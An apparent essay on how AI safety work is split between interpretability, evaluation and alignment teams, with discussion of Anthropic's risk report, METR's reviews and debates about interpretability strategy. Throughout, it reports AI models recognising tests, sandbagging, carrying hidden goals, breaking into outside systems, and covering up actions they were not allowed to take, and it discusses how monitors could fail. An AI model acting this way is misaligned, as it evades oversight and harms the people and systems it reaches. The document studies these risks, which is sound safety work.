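In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic tries to combine the evidence from all these methods into one argument. The 186-page report covers three dangers and treats misalignment in high-stakes settings most formally, according to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that it would very probably have noticed any severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from most of the misalignment that remains.

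The middle claim rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier Claude models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the models in question, and its assessment of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. As with monitors, combining them helps less if they can fail together. Experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones both depend heavily on tests, so a model that recognises tests could make both unreliable. Anthropic lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes as one of the argument's limitations.

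METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

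Limited capabilities will stop being reassuring as models improve. AISI has already found models solving much harder problems without writing out their reasoning, one of the abilities a model would need to act covertly. In November, METR again accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

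A model could behave well in every test, write nothing suspicious, and still have goals its developers would reject. Alignment trainers can't rule this out, because such a model would also have earned its rewards. Evaluators can't tell its behaviour from that of a model with good goals, and output monitors have no text to flag. Interpretability researchers can also examine the model's activations. They could find decisive evidence of such goals there, but finding none means little as long as their descriptions leave out part of every activation.

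### Who does what inside the companies

Anthropic's website lists separate teams for alignment, interpretability and red-teaming. Anthropic says the Frontier Red Team works to find the full extent of its models' capabilities, and the interpretability team studies how language models work internally. The alignment team does work from at least three rows of the table. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the team creates training methods, environments and datasets, and works on the persona that Claude should have. It also tests whether models stay honest and harmless, and builds safety structures around them.

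The interpretability team now shares some of this work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) investigates four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic published it under "Alignment", but Lindsey cites it as an example of the work the interpretability team has been investing in. He also wants his team to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, which used to be a question for the people doing the training. The interpretability and alignment teams ran the hidden-goal experiment together, and interpretability and misuse researchers built the company's probes together.

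Google DeepMind's interpretability team works more like a supplier to the other groups. Business Standard reports that specialist teams there carry out manual red-teaming alongside automated safety tests. The interpretability team built misuse probes for Gemini, and it offers to compare models trained with and without a safety technique so that whoever invented the technique can see what it changed. It also wants to find out what would make a chain of thought stop being informative, and to detect *sandbagging*, where a model does badly on purpose. An evaluator could reasonably claim either of these last two projects, but the interpretability team brings extra tools and a habit of asking what a result means.

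OpenAI's published work doesn't clearly separate interpretability teams from other safety groups. The company combines automated tests with expert reviews under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The Astra case left open why a model works less well for safety researchers, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic now considers that kind of question its responsibility.

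People also move between interpretability teams and other safety groups. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill built deception probes at Apollo Research and later co-wrote AISI's study of how text-based monitoring is weakening. Tim Hua, who used steering to suppress evaluation awareness in a model trained to write type hints, is apparently the same Hua who reviewed Anthropic's risk report for METR. Someone who has done that kind of experiment is well prepared to judge a company's claim that it has evaluation awareness under control.

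### What access changes

The cybersecurity investigation is an example of what company staff can do. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, and they found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, selected 9.2 million of these (about 2%) for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

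The fourth incident came to light because an outsider was going to review the company's records, even though no outsider could have searched 481 million internal transcripts, with or without training in interpretability. An outside reviewer can therefore help before reading anything, by giving the company a reason to check its records again for a different purpose.

Outside evaluators get very different amounts of material. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. For the misalignment review in October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, without altering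 any conclusion. But the right of veto is a problem even if unused, because the public might never hear about a review that a company had stopped.

METR had much more access for its November work on AI research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who says that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. He thinks reviewers with more access form a clearer picture. Mathur reports that Amodei has called for laws that would give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, notes that OpenAI will also allow some form of embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator with access to activations could repeat an interpretability team's experiments instead of reading about them, but would need interpretability skills to do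 so. Wider access would therefore increase the demand for these skills outside the companies.

Outside evaluators can also examine several companies at once, which no company's own team can do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month in early 2026.

Academics, non-profits and companies such as Goodfire mostly study models whose weights anyone can download. This limits them less than it used to. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata as saying that Goodfire's findings about neurons hold for models with up to trillions of weights, including the Chinese model Kimi K3. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind American ones. Outsiders can therefore steer, probe and take apart a model about as capable as the leading ones were a year ago, without asking permission. They could develop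 most of the field's methods this way. Barez and colleagues' survey has 27 authors, only one of whom lists an affiliation with a leading AI company, and comes with code that readers can use to reproduce key findings.

Researchers outside AI companies usually lack the history of the model. Without the training data, an outsider might have guessed why Claude answered in Russian but couldn't have confirmed it. They also don't see a company's incidents until the company publishes them. Explaining a recent failure of a closed model is therefore difficult or impossible for them, but developing and testing a general method is not much harder for them than for insiders.

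They can also continue long projects that company teams have set aside. Goodfire's neuron study is close to the old programme of reverse-engineering, and Cammarata thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. Results on open models are easier to check. McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, whereas anyone with enough computing power can download Qwen3-32B and examine its neurons.

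## Should interpretability researchers choose their work this way?

Knowing what interpretability researchers could do better than other groups is useful only if they choose projects accordingly. Google DeepMind's team has the impression that most people in the field follow their curiosity instead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that more of them start from a safety problem, check that it suits their particular skills, and measure their progress on a task. If the problem doesn't suit them, it suggests that they do something else.

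### Which premises the conclusion needs

Nanda and colleagues want advanced AI to go well, and want their work to help within about ten years. They believe that partial understanding of a model is enough to be useful, that proxy tasks keep researchers from fooling themselves, and that too many interpretability researchers now favour curiosity-driven work.

Nanda and colleagues could drop the ten-year horizon without weakening their argument much. They particularly value work that would be useful if AGI arrives in two to five years, but they would want quick feedback even if it were 20 years away, because they expect long-term progress to consist of shorter steps. Their belief about proxy tasks supports their advice on how to work more than their advice on what to work on, since researchers who reverse-engineer models can use proxy tasks too, and Nanda and colleagues would like them to.

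The conclusion does need the other three. Someone who wants to understand networks for the sake of science has no reason to switch to safety problems. If only complete understanding were useful, interpretability researchers would have nothing to offer until they had finished. The advice is for the *marginal* researcher, the next person to choose a project, so it depends on what everyone else is already doing.

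An invented field of 100 people shows how much depends on that last premise. Suppose that n people produce 10√n units of safety value by reverse-engineering, or 6√n by pragmatic work. One more person then adds about 5/√n or 3/√n:

| Reverse-engineers | Pragmatists | Value of one more reverse-engineer | Value of one more pragmatist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 74 | 26 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
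| 60 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

In this example, reverse-engineering is the better programme when both have the same number of people. But the next person should join the pragmatists if only 10 of the 100 people have done so, and the reverse-engineers if 40 have. Nanda and colleagues can therefore call reverse-engineering one bet among several, say that nobody needs to stop doing it, and still advise newcomers against it.

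### Ngo and Shah on breakthroughs

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made the broadest objection in the comments on the manifesto. He distrusts arguments about theories of change, impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years, because he expects them to steer people away from important science. He wrote that important contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that the benefits of the greatest ones are nearly impossible to describe beforehand. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, while considering only plans that would work within a decade.

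Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, whom the manifesto thanks for being right early about many of its points, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world is incremental. He thinks the many people who believe they can reduce the risk substantially without understanding intelligence from first principles should generally prefer incremental work. His examples included chain-of-thought monitoring, AI control and the interpretability of reasoning models. He argued that any of these could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps without anyone knowing in advance that the problem was solved.

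Ngo does want to know in advance. In a later comment he distinguished engineering, which tries to make models better aligned using whatever works, from science, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise beforehand. Shah pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science. Ngo also complained that some safety researchers no longer try to align models and mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians. He considers pragmatic interpretability much more principled, but fears that it will drift in the same direction. For example, a project to stop models acting differently in tests could end up mainly providing better evidence to company leaders.

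That fairly describes the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved Anthropic's evidence about the model but not the model's behavior. Still, a company deciding whether to release a model needs such evidence, and an evaluator can't provide it with a broken test.

Shah also doubted that Ngo's views fit together, since Ngo puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 50% and yet expects little from incremental work. Shah's argument uses a logistic curve, the same S-shaped function that turns a probe's score into a probability. If p is the chance that things go well and x measures everything people have done to prepare, then

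p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and a small improvement Δx raises p by about p(1 − p)Δx.

At p = 0.5, an improvement of 0.1 raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, but at p = 0.02 it adds only 0.2 percentage points. People who think the outcome is uncertain should therefore expect many modest improvements to help, while those who think disaster is nearly certain have more reason to gamble on a breakthrough.

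Shah acknowledged exceptions. There might be a 70% chance that the world is almost certainly fine and a 30% chance that it is almost certainly doomed, in which case small improvements would do little either way. Or people might be unable to tell which changes are improvements. Ngo seems closest to the second position. He is unsure whether most safety work is helpful, harmful or neutral on balance, and he thinks people must attempt something principled to contribute reliably. He names only two parts of AI safety that seem to him to meet this standard: mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to be a rational agent. By that standard, DeepMind's advice takes people out of one of the two fields he trusts.

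Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's view, because people remember the curious researchers who succeeded. Anyone deciding how to divide up a field would also need to know how many others followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing. Another commenter thought curiosity had led humanity into its current difficulties, since it drove most of the progress in AI until companies saw money in the field. Ngo replied that the early researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field set this aside when it began scaling up deep learning and pursuing easily measured scores. He admitted that it is easy to fit history to such a theory afterwards.

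Nanda and colleagues agree with Ngo more than their exchange suggests. They think he may be right that undirected research produces more of the very large successes, and they want some of the field to do it. Members of their team disagree about how much.

### Is partial understanding enough?

DeepMind's team now thinks of a network as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules of thumb that also help it perform. Interpretability researchers have had successes with the legible structure but have made little progress on the tail. The team is comfortable with methods that ignore the tail or only limit its possible effect.

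It describes several obstacles to going further. Networks appear to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons, which is called *superposition*. Networks also show *self-repair*, in which later components partly make up for one that researchers switch off, so the experiment understates what that component was doing. Larger sparse autoencoders keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones left out as error. Models also now do much of their work over long conversations, with random choices between tokens and calls to outside tools, and a complete account would have to include all of these.

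Partial understanding can improve safety only up to a point. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that neither interpretability nor black-box methods are on course to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks interpretability is worth the investment if it improves safeguards on the powerful systems that come before superintelligence.

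The forum post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* makes the same point by comparing pragmatic interpretability with complete understanding. It suggests that complete understanding could provide guarantees, such as certainty that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. Complete understanding might also let developers *retarget the search*, which means finding the part of a model that represents its aim and substituting a better one. Pragmatic interpretability appears to offer neither, and the post asks whether it only makes existing strategies more effective.

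Interpretability mostly makes other safety strategies work better. A probe improves monitoring and a steering vector makes a test more informative, but neither would keep a model safe by itself. The value of these tools depends on the strategies they support, which brings the question back to Ngo and Shah. Someone who shares Shah's confidence in monitoring and control should value tools that improve them, but someone who expects both to fail against a superintelligence will consider the improvement irrelevant.

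Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended reverse-engineering models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, posted four days after DeepMind's announcement. He compares reverse-engineering to using a debugger. A programmer looking for a bug can print a few values, learn a little, and try again. With a debugger, which shows everything the program is doing, the programmer may notice immediately that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks researchers most need a tool like this when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation, such as when it might be scheming.

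His other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's models. Researchers who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know whether it will keep working, or at least to get a warning before it fails. DeepMind's approach is weak on this point. Anthropic's researchers could show that their vectors reduced Claude's mentions of testing, but since they had only a rough idea why, they can't say which future change to the model would make the vectors useless.

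Gao and his colleagues have shown what fuller understanding can look like in small language models. They trained the models with nearly all weights set to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In one simple task, a model had to end a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could remove almost all of the network and still have a circuit that did the task and that a person could follow. But they had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and frontier models have many thousands of times more. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for frontier models.

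They respond to the point about future systems by arguing that the first really dangerous ones will probably resemble current language models, at least if those systems arrive soon. If the technology changes later, researchers who are used to studying the newest models can adapt. They add that much of what reverse-engineers learn doesn't transfer to new systems either. This argument is persuasive for the next few generations of models. After that, Gao's kind of knowledge would be more valuable if researchers could get it, but his results on small models don't yet show that researchers can.

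### Do proxy tasks keep researchers honest?

DeepMind's team came to value proxy tasks after pursuing more accurate sparse autoencoders in 2024 without learning whether they were useful. It considers a task good if success would persuade the researchers that they had come closer to their long-term goal. A task that meets this standard can later stop being informative. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss every lie that matters. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways their task could mislead them.

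Nanda and colleagues allow for curiosity within limits. They recommend starting with a setting that resembles future systems, exploring it freely for a fixed period (their own target is two weeks), and then finding a task that tests any discoveries. They allow one extension if the researcher has no task by then, and otherwise recommend moving on.

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's project on reasoning models, which the team supervised, followed this pattern. They measured how much the next-token probabilities of a reasoning model and the base model it was trained from differed at each point in the reasoning model's text. The probabilities were mostly similar, but they differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check or change its approach. When given the word "Wait", the base model also backtracked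 reasonably well.

So perhaps training had mainly taught the model *when* to backtrack. To test this idea, Venhoff and Arcuschin built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text and the reasoning model only determined when a steering vector should push the base model to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers thought of this task after they had the idea. DeepMind's team considers that acceptable because the hybrid could still have failed.

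Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores for longer and uses tasks mainly as a final check. The researchers pick an interesting question or behaviour and try features, probes, steering and planted openings until they understand it. According to the manifesto, for which Lindsey described his approach, he doesn't find objective tasks very helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much.

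The Sonnet 4.5 work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. The team wanted to learn how much the model misbehaves once it stops recognising tests, so the obvious task of finding the vector that causes the most blackmail would have ruined the experiment. Judging vectors by how well they suppressed the model's remarks about testing was not enough either, because several vectors eliminated those remarks but caused no blackmail. The team had to keep experimenting to understand why the vectors differed.

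In another project that Lindsey supervised, Christina Lu and her colleagues started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. They worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to measure how much a model was playing that character. This gave them something to test, such as whether holding the model at the Assistant end of this direction would make it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. If they had followed the two-week rule, they might well have stopped before noticing the direction.

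Nanda and colleagues accept that Lindsey's team can relax their rules because it has research taste and early access to new models, but they don't expect most of their readers to have these advantages. An academic who spends two months exploring a well-studied open model is more likely to find nothing, and so benefits more from a deadline than Lindsey does.

Some critics think tasks do more damage than this. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, argues that the approach combines the disadvantages of science and engineering. Researchers who work with activations have to build and maintain complicated tools, but reviewers compare their results with those of people who only wrote a prompt. Only projects that improve a score survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Eventually people recognise no other kind of progress. yogesh would rather have researchers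 commit openly either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

The essay's main example is the natural language autoencoder, which it says will probably fail on both counts. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of a description, and the description may mention thoughts the model never had. Both complaints are correct, but people can find the right explanation using a tool they can't fully explain, and this one has worked better than the essay suggests. Auditing agents found a hidden goal several times as often with it as without it, and it helped Anthropic's researchers trace Claude's Russian answers to faulty training data.

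DeepMind's team also partly answers the general argument, because it doesn't require every project to outperform prompting. Researchers should compare a new method with simpler ones, but when they offer an explanation, they need only use it to make a prediction that could easily have been wrong. For example, they predicted that Gemini would allow a shutdown once it knew which instruction took priority. Finding a hidden goal in somebody else's model also tests understanding as much as tools.

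The same researchers, however, believe that most of what interpretability now contributes to safety is methods, because today's models are too unlike future ones for most facts about them to be directly useful. They value their finding that a model represents whether it knows a person mainly as evidence that autoencoders are good for exploration. If most contributions are methods, most projects do have to compete with prompting, and the selection effect yogesh describes will affect them.

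*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues for judging the field by the actions it enables, which is a broader test than a benchmark score. The explanation of the Russian answers passes because developers could use it to repair the training data. The shutdown study also passes because developers could rewrite an instruction instead of treating the model as a schemer, and choosing not to raise an alarm is an action too. The test is much harsher on long projects. A correct map of half a network might enable no action, and a funder who applied the test every year would probably cancel the work before the map was finished.

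DeepMind's team accepts that consequence more readily than Gao would. It wants people to judge reverse-engineering by its results on tasks, like any other approach, and calls this one of its more controversial opinions. Gao's group measures how small a circuit can be while still doing its job. This can give researchers real feedback within days, but it only shows progress towards understanding a network, not what that understanding will be useful for.

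### Does the field still have too many curious researchers?

Nanda and colleagues expect curiosity-driven work to attract more people than it should because researchers find it satisfying, but they don't give a count. When they consider whether reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded, they say the objection is fair and the answer is hard to tell, since researchers may talk about complete understanding while doing something else day to day.

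The available numbers don't settle the question. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* put pragmatic work at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents, and McAleese counted 122 people at organisations he labelled as interpretability. Together, these figures would make pragmatists a quarter to a half of the field. In the invented example above, the advice switches to reverse-engineering once slightly more than a quarter of researchers are pragmatists, so most of that range would favour reverse-engineering. But the two sources drew the field's boundaries differently, and nobody has measured the value of either kind of work.

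The case for this advice also weakens as more people follow it, and Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards the work it recommends. According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, the team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

He bases this on the needs of current safety work. Developers have to understand past misbehaviour, catch new misbehaviour during training and deployment, and predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Reading a model's text is becoming less adequate for these tasks. Besides Claude Mythos 5.2's unwritten reasoning, Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other systems have also attacked real people and computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Somebody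 has to investigate such cases and explain their causes clearly to the public.

The team will continue some long-term basic research on how models think and on *generalization*, meaning how a model's training carries over to situations that the training didn't include. Generalization is also relevant to daily safety work, because a developer who could predict it would know beforehand whether rewarding a model for passing tests will also teach it to cheat.

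The two teams reached similar policies for different reasons. DeepMind's team was disappointed with reverse-engineering, so it thought it would give up little by leaving. Anthropic's update emphasizes how much more valuable the alternative has become. Good news about reverse-engineering would therefore weaken Lindsey's case less than DeepMind's, because the incidents would still need investigating. The teams' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Lindsey commented on a draft of DeepMind's manifesto and the two teams have clearly influenced each other.

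### Are neurons easier to read than researchers thought?

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* may be good news of this kind. Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers often cited as evidence a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

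He looked at the same pictures again for one thing they might have in common, and decided that the neuron detects V-shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it responds to pointed flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes push its activity the other way. The flames are a good check on his interpretation, since nobody would expect them from the old label of "cats and cars".

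Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several meanings got them by learning one thing and then extending to related things, which he calls *recursive generalization*. He found a neuron in a language model that responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". A reader who saw only the first and last examples would think them unrelated. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to encoded web addresses. According to the excerpts in Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata translated the Bengali, decoded the addresses, and found "pr" words in both.

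His audit of Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate *poles*. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and he couldn't yet explain 2–4%. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he had interpreted 1.7% of them in 2023. Using modern AI tools and a random sample of 500 neurons, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points, far too small to explain the difference. A change in what counts as having one meaning could explain much more of it, and Mowshowitz warns against treating the rise from the 2023 figure to Qwen's 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

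Neel Nanda's criticism is about that standard. IBTimes UK reports that he finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed to him. He called the work interesting, but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A clever enough person can find a common theme in almost any set of texts. The remedy is to write down the theme first and use it to predict what else will activate the neuron, ideally with other people making the predictions.

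Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) provides some independent support. It found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because it allows a neuron to mean one thing in a recipe and something unrelated in a legal contract. But it would still help researchers a good deal, since they could use the surrounding text to work out which meaning applies, as readers do with the word "bank".

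Nanda's other worry is that even if every label were right, researchers may not be able to guarantee that they understand everything a neuron does, because neurons act in combination. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks.

Small gaps also add up. If 3% of neuron poles are unexplained and a behaviour depends on 50 poles chosen at random, the chance that researchers can explain all 50 is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. Cammarata responds that gaps get easier to fill as researchers explain more of the network, because each neuron's meaning has to fit those of its neighbours, like the words in a crossword. He therefore suspects that understanding a whole network may be easier than extracting one fuzzy concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts that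 matter for alignment. He calls the idea that this approach might be most of what is needed for safety "highly speculative".

Reactions to the essay divided roughly by profession. According to one observer Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI staff from outside interpretability were ecstatic about it, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was fine. Gao would have as much reason as anyone to welcome proof that networks are readable, so his mild reaction is informative.

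### What success would change

If reverse-engineering turned out to be practical, its results could transform the work of every other safety group. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines developers turning down the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deceiving, finding out exactly why it did something strange, and supervising it in use with something close to a perfect brain scan. It also says that Cammarata may well be wrong, or right about neurons and wrong about what follows.

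The prospect would change who should do what well before anyone got that far. In the earlier hypothetical example, the evaluation team gave up two test suites for each investigation, and the interpretability team could complete five investigations in a year. Suppose the interpretability team's alternative is now to spend the year reverse-engineering rather than writing test suites. If that year is worth as much as 5 suites, the team gives up the equivalent of one suite per investigation, and it should investigate. If a breakthrough made the year worth 20 suites, the team would give up the equivalent of four per investigation, and the evaluation team should do the investigations instead. The comparative advantage shifts to the evaluation team when the year is worth more than 10 suites.

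A better map of the model would probably also make investigations faster. If the interpretability team could complete 20 a year instead of 5, it would again give up the equivalent of one suite for each investigation, even if reverse-engineering had the higher value. But a map that people could read without much training would speed up the evaluators too. Fewer uses of reverse-engineering would need an interpretability researcher the more completely it succeeded, just as misuse teams can now run probes that interpretability researchers helped to design.

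Researchers can respond to Cammarata's results before they know how far those results extend. University groups and independent researchers can test whether his labels predict a neuron's behaviour on new text, and they would give up less to do this than Lindsey's team would. If other people can use the labels to predict accurately, the company teams will have a reason to reconsider what they gave up, with a delay of only a few months.
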